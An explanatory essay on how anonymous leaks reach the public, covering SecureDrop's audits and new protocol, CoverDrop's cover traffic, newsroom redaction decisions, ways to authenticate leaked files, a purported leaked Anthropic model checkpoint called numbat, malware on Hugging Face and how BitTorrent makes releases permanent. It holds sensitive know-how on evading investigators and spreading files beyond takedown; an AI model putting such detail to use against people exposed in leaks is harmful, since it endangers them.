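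This probably explains why adoption has been slow. In early 2016 about thirty installations were running, some of them at activist groups, and more than eighty organisations were waiting for help to install one. Tor Project's *SecureDrop* page now puts the number of major news organisations using it at over 60. The two counts are not quite comparable, but many of the organisations on the waiting list apparently never got a system running.

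SecureDrop accepts uploads of up to 500 MB, according to its *How To Submit* page. A source can send only one file at a time, but it can be a ZIP archive containing many documents. This is enough for most leaks of documents. The war reports that Chelsea Manning compressed onto a single CD would have needed two uploads at most. A 140-gigabyte file of model weights would take 280 uploads over a slow network, and an archive of several terabytes would take thousands. SecureDrop recommends that a source with larger files message the journalist first.

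### What the auditors found

The foundation's policy is to have outside specialists examine SecureDrop before major changes. The first team, from the University of Washington with the security expert Bruce Schneier, spent thirty hours in 2013 trying to install the software and then gave up. They saw no obvious security flaws, but no ordinary newsroom could have used it.

Later audits have been reassuring. 7ASecurity's *Pentest Report* (2024) covered the public-facing server. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Help SecureDrop test WEBCAT Alpha* describes an audit that found one medium-severity vulnerability and two low-severity ones, all of which the developers fixed in release 2.10.0. In *Three years of SecureDrop*, legoktm (2025), one of those developers, counted the 2024 audit as the sixth and suggested that the earlier audits were partly why it found nothing major.

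In February 2026 two auditors from the German firm X41 D-Sec spent 16 working days examining a new version of the journalists' app and the laptop it runs on. Femmer and Sesterhenn (2026), in *Code Audit of SecureDrop Electron Application*, reported four vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and three of low severity. The medium one would let an attacker who already controlled the laptop's connection compartment read journalists' replies, but they thought gaining that control would be very difficult. One low-severity flaw, since fixed, might have let a malicious source access another source's document while a journalist was converting files for printing. X41 D-Sec's *Review of SecureDrop Workstation* (2026) explains that two of the flaws will remain until the foundation changes how the server and laptop communicate.

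Femmer and Sesterhenn also listed 26 weaknesses with no direct security impact. One is that the server encrypts the submissions, so the official's report exists there in readable form between upload and encryption. Seizing the server after encryption would not expose the report, but someone who had secretly taken control of the server beforehand could copy every report as it came in. The auditors also noted that administrators can compromise every part of the system and could be coerced.

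### The SecureDrop Protocol

The remedy is end-to-end encryption, in which the sender's device encrypts a message and only the recipient's device can decrypt it. Signal, a messaging app popular with journalists, uses it, and a SecureDrop engineer built a prototype with Signal's method. The prototype was unsuitable because Signal keeps changing its keys during a conversation, so the app has to store a good deal of information between messages. SecureDrop is supposed to leave nothing on a source's computer, and a returning source has only a seven-word passphrase.

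Myers considered two ways around this and rejected both. The server could store each source's information in encrypted form and return it when the source logs in. But a SecureDrop site may get only one or two users a day, so an observer who saw a new encrypted file would know that the newspaper had a new source. An observer would learn nothing from a new file on a service with millions of users. Alternatively, every visitor could download all the waiting messages and try to decrypt each one. But then anyone could count the messages, and an intelligence agency could save copies every day and decrypt them once it had a quantum computer able to break the encryption.

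In the foundation's design, called the SecureDrop Protocol, a visitor who asks for new messages first receives a set of clues. Every visitor gets the same number, 500 in Myers's example. Suppose three messages are waiting and one is for the ministry official. Her browser downloads 500 clues, three of them real and 497 filler, and tries her key on each. One opens and contains what she needs to download her message. A stranger also gets 500 clues but can open none of them, whether or not any messages are waiting. The server generates a new set for each request, so the stranger cannot learn anything by comparing today's clues with yesterday's.

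Berra, Linker and colleagues (2026), in *The SecureDrop Protocol*, set out the full design. The work is a collaboration between the foundation and ETH Zurich, a Swiss university. Besides end-to-end encryption, it has three features that matter to a source:

- Sources are "stateless", which means that their devices store nothing between visits.
- Messages are deniable. In cryptography this usually means that a decrypted message does not prove who wrote it, because the recipient could have produced the same thing.
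- The encryption combines a conventional method with one designed to resist quantum computers, so that an agency saving messages for later would have to break both.

Berra and colleagues analysed the protocol's security using Tamarin, a program that assumes the encryption is unbreakable and checks whether an attacker could still defeat the protocol by intercepting, replaying or altering messages. They also wrote game-based proofs, which don't assume perfect encryption. Each proof defines a contest, such as guessing which of two messages a sender encrypted. It then shows that an attacker who could win more often than by chance could also break one of the underlying cryptographic methods, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. Together, the two analyses are much stronger evidence of security than an audit, which can only report the flaws the auditors happened to find. But they cover only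 the design, so programmers can still make mistakes when they implement it.

In benchmarks, the protocol runs at a practical speed in a web browser, even though trying a key on hundreds of clues takes much more work than downloading one message.

Encrypting a message in the official's browser raises another problem, because the browser has to run code from the newspaper's server. Someone who controlled the server could send her altered code that leaked the message before encrypting it. SecureDrop currently avoids this by asking sources to turn off JavaScript, the language such code is written in. The Freedom of the Press Foundation is developing WEBCAT, a tool that would let a browser verify the code before running it.

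The foundation planned to start integrating the protocol in 2026. If it succeeds, newspapers may be able to rent a server from a cloud company instead of keeping two in the office, which would remove much of the burden that has held SecureDrop back. Investigators could then go to the cloud company without the newspaper knowing, as they could with an email provider, but the company would have only encrypted messages to give them.

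### Hiding in a crowd of readers

None of this hides the official's use of Tor. *CoverDrop* (Ahmed-Rengers, Vasile and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a document that only 67 civil servants could have leaked. An intelligence agency that monitors the internet can look for the one who recently downloaded Tor, without breaking any encryption.

*Express* (2019), a design for a private messaging system, makes the same point more generally. If only journalists and their sources use a system, sending any message through it marks the sender as a source. To hide sources, the system also needs messages from other people, called cover traffic, and it is hard to find enough people willing to send them.

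CoverDrop hides a source among the other people who use a newspaper's app. It makes every copy of the app send messages, whether or not the user is writing to a journalist. Researchers at the University of Cambridge designed it and then developed it with the Guardian, which first deployed it in April 2025 under the name Secure Messaging. *CoverDrop White Paper* (Hugenroth, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) describes the working version.

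The official opens the Guardian's app, selects a journalist and writes a message. The app compresses the text and pads it to a fixed 512 bytes, which is typically enough for more than 800 characters. It encrypts the result with the journalist's public key, then again with the key of the CoverNode, a server on the Guardian's premises.

Each time any reader closes the app, it waits for a random period, typically averaging about ten minutes, and then sends two messages. For nearly everyone, both are dummies. If the official has written something, her message replaces one of them. Someone watching her connection sees two messages of the usual size at a usual time.

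The CoverNode collects incoming messages, removes the outer layer of encryption and discards the dummies. It shuffles the real messages and publishes them in a batch called a dead drop. In the white paper's example settings, a dead drop always contains 500 messages. The CoverNode publishes one once 500,000 messages have arrived, or after an hour if at least 100,000 have. If only 60 real messages have arrived, it adds 440 new dummies. The batching and shuffling stop an observer from matching an incoming message with an outgoing one.

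Each journalist's app downloads the whole dead drop and tries its key on all 500 messages. Replies come in smaller dead drops, which every reader's app downloads. Under the example settings, these downloads use up to 500 kilobytes a day, about as much as one news story with pictures.

CoverDrop also tries to protect a source whose phone is taken. The app creates an encrypted storage area of the same size on every phone, including the phones of people who have never opened the messaging feature. A wrong passphrase produces the same warning whether or not the owner has used that feature. On phones with a suitable security chip, the passphrase is only three words long, but the chip limits guessing to about one attempt a second, so trying every combination would take about 14,000 years. But someone who secretly copied the storage twice could see whether it had changed, and spyware that records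 the screen would capture messages as the source typed them.

A source has to trust the newspaper more with CoverDrop than with SecureDrop. The app connects without Tor, so the companies that carry the Guardian's traffic can see the source's internet address. Someone who recorded that traffic and obtained the CoverNode's private key could work out which phones had sent real messages. The key changes at least every two weeks to limit the damage. Hugenroth and colleagues assume that the Guardian will not try to unmask its sources.

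The largest limitation of CoverDrop for a mass disclosure is that it carries only text, so a source cannot use it to send photographs or an archive. CoverDrop is a safer way to start the conversation, and once a journalist has made contact, they can direct the source to SecureDrop or ask for paper copies by post.

### How much does the crowd help?

Suppose investigators can watch the internet connections of all 67 civil servants and know which channel the leaker used. In the white paper's illustrative figures, 30 million people, about half the British population, have the app installed, and 5 million of them open it on a given day. Suppose also that civil servants are typical of the population.

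| What investigators can establish | Size of the anonymity set | Chance that a random accusation is right |
|---|---|---|
| 67 people had the document | 67 | 1 in 67 |
| The leaker used Tor, and one of the 67 did | 1 | Certain |
| The leaker used the news app | About 33 | About 1 in 33 |
| The leaker used the news app on a known day | 5 or 6 | About 1 in 5 or 6 |

Cover traffic has reduced the chance of identifying the source from certainty to 1 in 33. The source is hidden among only 33 people rather than all 30 million readers, because the rest never had the document. That group shrinks further if something reveals the day the message was sent, since only one user in six opens the app on any given day.

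The assumptions are also generous. Hugenroth and colleagues chose their figures without reference to any real app. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues found that the Guardian's app had between 5 million and 10 million installations worldwide on Google Play. If one civil servant in ten had the app, the set would be six or seven people, and if the day were known, the source might well be alone in it. CoverDrop therefore works best for a source whose colleagues use the same news app. It would do more good if several popular apps adopted it, and the developers have published the code so that other news organisations can.

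### What newsrooms actually receive

The most detailed evidence on how journalists use these systems is now ten years old. The Tow Center's study drew on interviews with twelve journalists and three administrators at ten of the organisations that ran SecureDrop in early 2016. People at nine of the ten said SecureDrop had been generally valuable. The exception was ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, where new sources with possible stories wrote in about once a week but rarely had useful leads.

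Barton Gellman, who had reported on the Snowden files for the Washington Post, ran a personal SecureDrop. Over twenty months he received more than 500 messages from about 100 usernames. Fewer than a tenth of these contacts provided useful information, and three gave him something significant. That is a good result for one reporter, though Gellman was unusually well known to people with secrets.

Much of the rest was junk. Hackers wrote in to test the system, and about twenty people offered Gellman elaborate conspiracy theories. Four of the submissions he received contained malware, including one that posed as a list of stolen credit card numbers. Trolls sent Gawker, a gossip site, pictures of dead bodies. At The New Yorker, more than half of the early submissions were fiction or poetry. An editor at Toronto's Globe and Mail had a better experience and thought the extra effort of using SecureDrop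 put off people who were not serious.

It is hard to say how many published stories came from these submission systems, because most newsrooms will not discuss it. Naming the channel could help investigators find the source, and the Globe and Mail had a policy of never doing so. The Intercept made an exception in a November 2015 story about Securus, a company that runs phone services for prisons. An anonymous hacker had used SecureDrop to send records of more than 70 million calls, which showed that Securus had recorded prisoners' conversations with their lawyers. The editors decided that mentioning SecureDrop could not hurt the source, because they did not know who the source was and the source had dropped out of contact soon after delivering the files.

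The Securus leak shows that a complete archive can pass through SecureDrop to a newspaper that never finds out who sent it. It is weaker evidence about insiders, since The Intercept described the source as a hacker. The nine satisfied organisations gave believable answers, but their staff had invested time in the system and could not be pressed for examples, so the answers cannot be checked.

More recent interviews focus on the inconvenience. At a 2019 workshop with British news organisations, journalists complained that handling files by hand delayed each SecureDrop message by around a day. Building trust between a source and a reporter may take several exchanges, so a short conversation could take a week. Hugenroth and colleagues later interviewed five editors and reporters at the Guardian, where reporters had no direct access to SecureDrop and a small technical team relayed messages for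 them. The Workstation should reduce the delay because nobody has to carry files between computers any more, but messages will still queue in newsrooms where only a few specialists handle them.

According to the same interviews, a source who is anonymous at first rarely stays completely anonymous to the reporter, who has to confirm, for example, that someone making claims about a company really works there. Reporters also prefer to meet sources in person, and they often ask people who write through SecureDrop to switch to Signal. In practice, these systems mainly hide the source from everyone outside the newsroom.

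### Before the upload

A submission system can protect only the people who use it from the start. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues examined the websites of 24 news organisations and found that twelve offered an encrypted way to get in touch, but only three of those linked to it from their home page. Journalists in their workshops described sources who first made contact insecurely and switched to a safer channel when the conversation became serious. By then a phone company or an email provider may already have a record connecting the source to the journalist. Manning used Tor to upload her files in 2010, but she had earlier left her Skype number and email address on the New York Times's tip line.

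Newspapers cannot easily train sources to avoid this, because they do not know who the sources will be. Better links and clearer instructions would help. Putting the secure option inside an app that people already use would also help, which is the best argument for CoverDrop.

The other gap is at the source's workplace, and no newspaper can close it. If the ministry logs who opens the report, the official's name is in that log before she contacts anyone.

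## Checking and redacting material from an unknown source

When the official's report reaches the newsroom, nobody there can identify who sent it. To decide what to do with it, an editor has to consider whether it is genuine, whether the public needs to see it, and whom it would hurt.

### Who decides, and how long it takes

At a newspaper, the editors decide what to redact, usually with a lawyer's advice. In 2010 the New York Times sent the State Department the leaked diplomatic cables it planned to post and invited objections. The paper accepted some of the suggested redactions and refused others. Consulting the government alerts editors to dangers they cannot see for themselves, but it also gives the government time to go to court.

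Newspapers also make redaction mistakes. In January 2014 the New York Times posted one of Edward Snowden's documents with black boxes over the sensitive passages, but the text was still in the file underneath, so readers could copy out the name of an NSA employee.

The Panama Papers were too large for one newspaper. A source using the name John Doe gave the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung 11.5 million files from Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm that set up offshore companies. The newspaper shared them with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), a non-profit in Washington, which brought in nearly 400 journalists from about 80 countries. They worked on the files for about a year and began publishing together on 3 April 2016.

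Even 400 people could not read everything, since an equal share would have been about 29,000 files each, or 115 every working day for a year. ICIJ instead made the text searchable, and reporters looked for people they knew about in their own countries. This worked well because they could recognize names that a reporter in Munich might not, such as that of the wife of Iceland's prime minister. The prime minister resigned within days of the first stories.

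ICIJ never released the whole archive. In May 2016 it published a database of more than 200,000 offshore entities and the people connected with them, but left out emails, bank details, passports and phone numbers. WikiLeaks complained that holding back more than 99% of the documents was "1% journalism". The complaint has some merit, since outsiders cannot look for what the reporters missed. But most of Mossack Fonseca's clients were not public figures, and some had not broken any law.

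Distributed Denial of Secrets, or DDoSecrets, falls somewhere between ICIJ and WikiLeaks. Emma Best, an American reporter, and Thomas White, who had helped run an online black market, founded it in 2018. Its early releases included files from Russia's interior ministry that WikiLeaks had reportedly declined to host in full. The founders considered making all their data public but changed their minds after feedback. The group now releases some archives to everyone and limits others that contain a lot of personal information to journalists and researchers. In February 2021, for example, it gave journalists access to hundreds of thousands of financial documents from Myanmar's company registry.

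BlueLeaks, the best-known public release by DDoSecrets, shows how difficult the choice can be. Hackers identifying themselves with the Anonymous movement took 269 gigabytes of files from American fusion centers, which share intelligence between police forces. DDoSecrets published the files on 19 June 2020, during nationwide protests against police violence. Its members had spent about a week removing data, including information about crime victims and children. Best acknowledged that they had probably missed some. An association of fusion centers soon warned its members that the files included bank account numbers and images of suspects.

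The public had a strong interest in how police were monitoring protesters, and after the leak legislators in Maine introduced a bill to close the state's fusion center. The public had no such interest in people's bank account numbers. A restricted release would have better protected the people in the files, but it would have required a small collective to decide who counts as a journalist, and it would have kept the files from local activists who knew which police documents mattered.

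With a bare upload, whoever has the file decides everything, and the public sees it as soon as the transfer finishes.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Time spent before release | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newspaper (the Pentagon Papers) | Editors | About three months | Stories and selected documents |
| A consortium (the Panama Papers) | ICIJ and the editors of its partner outlets | About a year | Stories, selected documents and a limited database |
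| DDoSecrets (BlueLeaks) | Members of the collective | About a week | Nearly the whole archive |
| A bare upload | The uploader | None | Everything, real or fake |

The extra time allows for checking as well as redaction. Reading the table as a ranking would be unfair, though, because a year's delay also harms people if the files describe a continuing abuse.

### Testing a document without a name

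Reporters usually compare the document with facts they already know. With the Panama Papers, they could use court records, company registers and an older, smaller set of Mossack Fonseca data that German tax authorities had bought. A large archive is easier to test than a single page, because a forger would have to keep thousands of dates, signatures and account numbers consistent with outside records. But passing such a test is little evidence that any one file is genuine. Someone could slip a forged memo into a million genuine ones, and a random check would almost certainly miss it.

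Another method is to ask the owner. In March 2026 an accidental data leak exposed material about an unreleased Anthropic model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*, reported that the company had confirmed it was testing the model with early customers. What appeared to be the leaked drafts later surfaced online. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), they matched the published account and came in two versions that differed only in the model's name. For readers, the company's confirmation was much better evidence than the drafts, since anyone who had seen the news story could have written a plausible blog post.

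The owner of a leaked document may refuse to comment on it, or lie about it. Showing the owner a copy can also help them identify the source, so reporters sometimes have to describe the document instead.

Emails sometimes carry proof of their origin, because many mail servers sign outgoing messages using DKIM, a system designed to stop spammers from faking addresses. The server computes a hash of the message and transforms it with a private key. Anyone can check the result with the public key that the sender's organisation posts online.

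The toy RSA key from the first section works for this too. Suppose a message's hash is 4. The server raises 4 to the private exponent, 7, divides by 33 and attaches the remainder, 16. A reporter raises 16 to the public exponent, 3, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If someone has changed a word of the message, its hash will no longer be 4 and the check will fail.

Checking the cryptographic signatures on emails doesn't require the source's name or the owner's cooperation, but it works for only part of a typical archive. In 2022 the Washington Post asked two security experts to examine a copy of a hard drive said to come from a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, the US president's son. They could verify nearly 22,000 of its 129,000 emails, or about 17%. The rest could still be genuine, since some messages have no signature and others lose theirs when software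 alters the file. A valid signature shows that a message went through a particular organisation's server, but not who typed it or whether its contents are true.

The cryptographer Matthew Green has argued that email is flawed because a signature meant to block spam for a few days can authenticate stolen private messages years later, which helps blackmailers as well as reporters. He wants companies to publish their old private keys so that anyone could forge an old signature, which would make old signatures unreliable as evidence. Journalists would then lose one of their few tests that do not depend on trust.

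### Proving membership of a group

A source can use a ring signature to prove that she works at a ministry without revealing who she is. The signature shows that someone on a list of employees signed a document, but not which person.

Suppose the list has three people, each with a pair of RSA keys. Anyone can run a number through a person's public key, but only that person can reverse the result. The document's hash sets a target, say 100. A valid signature is three numbers that add up to 100 after each is run through a different person's public key.

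The official picks a random number for each of her two colleagues and runs it through that colleague's public key. In a simple version, the three results must add up to 100. If her colleagues' numbers come out as 35 and 40, she uses her private key to find a number that comes out as 25 when run through her own public key. A reporter can run all three numbers through the public keys and check the total, but cannot tell which one the official found with her private key. Real schemes combine the results in a more complicated way, because addition would be too easy to cheat. The colleagues do not have to agree to take part, or even know about it.

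Few people have public keys, so Maheswaran, Jackowitz and colleagues (2014), in *Crypto-Book*, proposed assigning a pair of keys to every Facebook account. Several independent servers each create a part of the private key, and the account owner collects the parts by logging in. The key stays secret as long as at least one server is honest. The team ran ten servers around the world, and collecting a key from all of them took less than 90 seconds.

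Maheswaran and colleagues also built Crypto-Drop, an addition to SecureDrop. A source chooses a list of people, such as employees of the same company, signs the document and submits it as usual. When the journalist downloads the document, they see the list and confirmation that someone on it signed. For a list of 100 people, making the signature took 0.56 seconds and checking it 0.38 seconds.

Crypto-Drop uses "linkable" ring signatures, which let a journalist tell whether the same person signed two documents. This helps when a source sends material in several batches. However, someone who later obtains a private key can work out which old signatures were made with it. The original RSA version does not have this weakness, but its keys cannot be split between servers in the same way.

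A Facebook profile is weak evidence of employment. A forger could create a fake profile and list it with those of 99 real employees, so the journalist would have to check every name. Maheswaran and colleagues assume that the social network will not impersonate its users to collect their keys, although requiring a second account, such as PayPal, makes impersonation harder. As with CoverDrop's crowd of readers, the list hides the source only among the members who could have had the document.

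Newsrooms do not seem to have adopted ring signatures. A source who trusts a reporter can show her a staff pass, which is simpler and gives the reporter more information. Ring signatures would be most useful to a source who trusts no one, including the publisher.

### The numbat upload

In *numbat*, an anonymous user called burner22 offered the public what was supposedly a checkpoint from Anthropic's next large model. The user posted it in November 2026 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights, or parameters, that a developer saves during training. Burner22 claimed that this one had about 14 trillion parameters in 772 files totaling 7.72 terabytes, but Hugging Face displayed a count of 6.8 trillion.

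A genuine model could produce this mismatch, even though it looks like a forger's mistake. burner22 says the weights are in NVFP4, a compressed format. In this format, which *SharQ* (2026) describes, each weight gets four bits, enough for a sign and one of eight sizes from 0 to 6. Every group of 16 weights shares an eight-bit scale, and the computer multiplies each stored value by that scale. If the scale is 0.01, a stored 3 means 0.03. A group therefore takes 16 × 4 + 8 = 72 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight.

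The upload's stated total is 7,720,300,817,720 bytes, or about 61.8 trillion bits. At 4.5 bits per weight, that is 13.7 trillion weights, which fits burner22's "about 14 trillion". Two four-bit weights fit into one byte, so a program that counts each byte as one parameter gets half that number, or roughly 6.9 trillion. This is close to the 6.8 trillion that Hugging Face displayed.

Developers usually leave a few layers uncompressed, which could explain the remaining difference. For example, 13.44 trillion compressed weights and 80 billion 16-bit weights would take up 7.72 terabytes. The site should show a count of 6.8 trillion for these files if it excludes the scales, or about 7.6 trillion if it includes them.

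Genuine models show similar gaps between the developer's parameter count and the one Hugging Face displays. NVIDIA (2025) lists DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, at 671 billion parameters, while Hugging Face displays 397 billion for NVIDIA's four-bit version. But for NVIDIA's four-bit version of a newer DeepSeek model (NVIDIA, 2026), the site and the developer both give 304 billion. The displayed count depends on how a developer stores the numbers, so it is not much use as a test of authenticity. A forger who filled the same format with meaningless numbers would get the same count as an insider with the real weights.

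Most of burner22's evidence has this problem. One argument was that the files are consistent with each other, since every table of numbers is the right size and every scale fits its group of weights. But a program that writes a model file produces this consistency automatically, whatever numbers go into it.

Two joke uploads passed their file format's checks even though every parameter in them was zero. The first, *vacuum-16t*, is a "model" with 16.5 trillion parameters. Each file begins with a header that lists the shape of every table inside, and the site calculates the parameter count from those shapes without reading the tables. Because every block of zeros is identical, the uploader had to send only one, and transferred about 692 kilobytes for 8.25 terabytes of files. The second, *leviathan-19t*, raised the record to 19 trillion parameters.

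Someone faking numbat would want numbers less suspicious than zeros. Random numbers would work, but sending 7.72 terabytes of them would take about 17 hours at a gigabit per second. They could save most of that time by repeating one random block, but anyone comparing the files would notice the repetition.

The name is no better as evidence, because anyone could have taken it from the leaked source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to burner22, that code contained the comment "Remove this section when we launch numbat". Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported the leak in March, eight months before the upload.

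Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change the odds that the upload is genuine. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by how likely the evidence would be from a genuine leaker, divided by how likely it would be from a forger. Suppose a reader starts with odds of 1 to 99, a 1% chance that the upload is genuine. Consistent file sizes are about equally likely from either source, so the chance stays at about 1%. If burner22 had provided something 100 times more likely to come from an insider than from a forger, the chance would have risen to about 50%.

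Sceptics claimed that the numbers in the files were random. Running the model could test this, unlike any of the checks that burner22 listed. The model's vocabulary has 131,072 tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model predicts. A model with random weights does about as well as guessing, with a one in 131,072 chance of getting the next token right, or 17 bits of uncertainty per token (2¹⁷ = 131,072). A well-trained model gets this down to a few bits on ordinary text, so one page would be enough to tell the two apart.

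The obstacle is hardware, since burner22 estimates that just holding the weights would take about 85 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. A test that needs less hardware is to look at the table that gives each token its own list of numbers. Related words such as "cat" and "cats" have similar lists in a trained model, but not in one with random weights. The table should fit in one or two of the 772 files.

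Even a model that worked might not be Anthropic's. Researchers have been developing ways to recognise a model from its answers. 数字生命卡兹克 (2026), in *AI说不出的随机数，成了鉴别套壳大模型最好的照妖镜*, describes an experiment by Tomáš Bruckner of the Prague University of Economics, who asked 165 models for a random number from 1 to 100, thirty times each. The Chinese model Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 strongly favoured 47. Bruckner combined ten such tasks into a "behavioural fingerprint", which might catch someone passing off a familiar model under a new name. It would help less with numbat, because burner22 described an unfinished model that had not yet been trained to answer questions, and there is no public version to compare it with.

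The upload could be genuine, but no test or company statement seems to have settled the matter by early December 2026. The description's question-and-answer section includes "Is this real?" with the answer "Yes", but burner22 gave the public very little reason to believe it.

### Publishing without an editor

A fake model wastes people's time and bandwidth, but releasing real files unread can do far more damage, as WikiLeaks found in 2011 when its unredacted cables became public. In July 2016 WikiLeaks promoted what it called the emails of Turkey's ruling party and linked to related files that Emma Best had uploaded. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci found that these files included the personal details of what appeared to be nearly every female voter in most of the country's provinces. Publishing home addresses can endanger women there who are hiding from violent relatives. Best removed the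 files after learning what was in them, and co-founded DDoSecrets two years later.

Subtle forgeries are another danger, and Assange said they worried him most. In 2017 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, compared a document stolen from an American journalist's email with the version that hackers had released. The hackers had edited it to make critics of the Kremlin appear to be receiving American money. Citizen Lab could prove this because the journalist still had the original. Without it, the changes would have been hard to detect, since most of the text was real.

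Files from an unknown source can also contain malware. Newsrooms using SecureDrop open submissions on an isolated machine, but someone who downloads a supposed leak at home usually has no such protection. The numbat weights themselves are fairly safe because their file format holds only numbers. But burner22 also supplied program code, and one of the suggested ways to load the model requires the user to let that code run. There is no evidence that the code was malicious, but the offer of an unreleased Anthropic model would be a very effective way to get people to run malware. Hugging Face counted 5,846 downloads in a month.

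Attackers have used Hugging Face to distribute malware. 新浪网's *HuggingFace现山寨OpenAI模型项目，内含恶意木马* (2026) reports that the security firm HiddenLayer found malware in a repository posing as an OpenAI project. Linford (2026), in *Hugging Face malware scan shows the power of looking inside*, describes a scan of all 3.27 million public repositories that found five models with malware in their templates, the instructions that arrange a conversation before the model reads it. The scan could find only the kinds of attack it looked for. Hugging Face disabled all five models, but by then people had downloaded them 2,428 times.

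## How torrents, imageboards and mirrors make a release permanent

Hugging Face can delete burner22's upload from its servers at any time, but not the copies other people have made. The site's download count is a poor guide to how many complete copies exist, since people can download just one small file from a repository. A release becomes hard to withdraw once enough people have all of it and are willing to share it. BitTorrent, which the American programmer Bram Cohen released in 2001, spreads large files by having downloaders share them with each other.

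### How a torrent works

When a thousand people download a file from one server, they all share that server's connection. With BitTorrent, they also upload parts of the file to each other. A torrent is a file or folder that people share like this, and the computers sharing it form a swarm. A seeder is a computer in the swarm that has a complete copy and stays connected to share it.

Suppose someone wants to share a 130-gigabyte file, about the size of an AI model with 65 billion weights. Her software cuts the file into equal pieces. *The BitTorrent Protocol Specification* (Cohen, 2008) gives 256 kilobytes as the most common piece size, but people usually choose larger pieces for a file this big. At 16 megabytes each, there are 7,749 pieces. The software computes a 20-byte hash of each piece and lists the hashes with the file's name and size. The list takes up about 155 kilobytes. A hash of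 the list, called the info-hash, identifies the torrent.

A downloader's computer connects to others that have the same info-hash and requests the pieces it lacks from those that hold them. It hashes each piece on arrival and rejects any that doesn't match the list. People can therefore download from strangers without worrying that one of them has altered the file, although the first uploader may have been sharing a fake.

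BitTorrent also rewards people for sharing. In the version Cohen describes, a computer uploads to four others at a time, mostly those that have been sending it data fastest. One of the four places rotates every 30 seconds regardless of who has been sending data, so newcomers can get a first piece to trade. Downloaders usually ask for the rarest pieces first, which reduces the risk that the only holder of a piece leaves before anyone has copied it.

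### Finding the swarm

A newcomer has to find the other members. Originally this required a tracker, a server that lists who is sharing each torrent. The tracker never holds the file, but if a court shuts it down, newcomers may be unable to join.

*DHT Protocol* (Loewenstern and Norberg, 2008) describes a replacement for the central tracker in which "each peer becomes a tracker". The peers keep the lists of who is sharing each torrent in a distributed hash table, or DHT. Each computer has a random identification number as long as an info-hash, and it stores the lists for torrents whose info-hashes are close to its own number. To measure the distance between two numbers, the software compares them in binary, writing a 1 where the digits differ and a 0 where they match. With four-digit numbers, the info-hash 1011 is at distance 0010, or 2, from computer 1001, and at distance 1000, or 8, from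 computer 0011.

The newcomer's computer queries any computer it knows for others closer to the info-hash, then queries those, and so on. Each step typically cuts the distance at least in half, so a search among a million computers takes about 20 steps at most. Several computers near the info-hash hold the same list, so shutting down one of them has very little effect.

With the DHT, a newcomer doesn't need the list of hashes in advance either. *Extension for Peers to Send Metadata Files* (Hazel and Norberg, 2008) describes a magnet link that has to contain only the info-hash, which is 40 characters long. The software looks up the swarm in the DHT, downloads the list of hashes from its members and checks the list against the info-hash. The uploader therefore has to post only one line of text to publish a 130-gigabyte file, and anyone who has saved that line can still join the swarm after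 the original post is gone.

BitTorrent does not hide the people who share a file. Members of a swarm connect to each other directly, so they can see each other's internet addresses. In *Unraveling BitTorrent's File Unavailability*, Kaune, Cuevas Rumín and colleagues (2009) followed 46,227 torrents for 38 days and collected 98% of the addresses in them, from 29 million users. Police could do the same. The first uploader is particularly exposed, because at the start nobody else has the complete file.

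### How fast a file spreads

Let F be the size of the file in bits and N the number of downloaders. The first uploader can send u_s bits per second, downloader i can send u_i, and the slowest downloader can receive d_min. Lecture slides from Princeton University give the shortest possible time for everyone to get the file:

- From one server: max{NF/u_s, F/d_min}
- With peers uploading to each other: max{F/u_s, F/d_min, NF/(u_s + Σu_i)}

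When one server sends a file to N people, it has to upload N complete copies through its own connection. Distribution takes as long as those uploads, or as long as the slowest downloader needs to receive one copy, whichever is longer. With a torrent, the first uploader has to send every part of the file at least once, but the whole swarm shares the work of sending the N copies.

A 130-gigabyte file contains 1.04 × 10¹² bits. A single uploader sending 100 megabits per second would need 1.04 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 10⁸ seconds, or about 120 days, to send it to 1,000 downloaders. In a torrent swarm, the downloaders also upload to each other. If each can send 20 megabits per second and receive at least 100, the swarm can upload 100 + 1,000 × 20 = 20,100 megabits per second, and everyone can have the file in about 14 hours.

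| Downloaders | One server | BitTorrent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29 hours | 9.6 hours |
| 1,000 | 120 days | 14.4 hours |
| 100,000 | 33 years | 14.4 hours |

The time hardly grows after the first thousand downloaders because each newcomer adds upload capacity as well as demand.

Permanence depends most on F/u_s, the time the first uploader needs to send one complete copy, which is 2.9 hours here. Police could stop the release by seizing her computer before then. Afterwards, the swarm may collectively have every piece, in which case it can finish without her. The FBI had at least a week to stop the release of the Pentagon Papers.

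Real swarms are slower than these minimum times. The formula assumes that nobody leaves early and that every member always has a piece somebody else needs. In *Heterogeneous download times in bandwidth-homogeneous BitTorrent swarms* (2021), Murai, Rocha and colleagues tested a swarm with one seeder and five downloaders, all with the same upload speed. When they changed the gaps between arrivals, all five finished at nearly the same moment, so the last to arrive needed about half as long as the first. The first could get new pieces only as fast as the seeder sent them, while the others could also get older pieces from earlier arrivals.

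Large releases are still harder to copy. At the same speeds, the first uploader would need a week to send one copy of the 7.72-terabyte numbat upload, and a large swarm would need at least five weeks to finish. Most people don't have that much free disk space.

### What an imageboard adds

A magnet link only works if people see it, and imageboards such as 4chan provide an audience. Many 4chan users are comfortable with torrents, and some will copy a forbidden file because it is forbidden. In 2023, someone posted a torrent of the weights of Meta's LLaMA model on 4chan.

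Users post on 4chan without accounts, so readers can't look up a poster's username or history. Threads also disappear quickly, because each board holds a limited number and new ones push out the old. In a 2011 study of 4chan's busiest board, Michael Bernstein and colleagues found that half of its threads lasted less than four minutes. This makes the board a poor archive, but a post with a magnet link only has to stay up until a few readers have joined the swarm. Other websites also save copies of many threads before they disappear.

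4chan limits attachments to a few megabytes, so a larger release has to be hosted elsewhere. Nobody checks whether the files are real, and an anonymous poster has no reputation to lose by faking them. Posters are anonymous to other users, but 4chan records their IP addresses, and a court can order it to hand them over.

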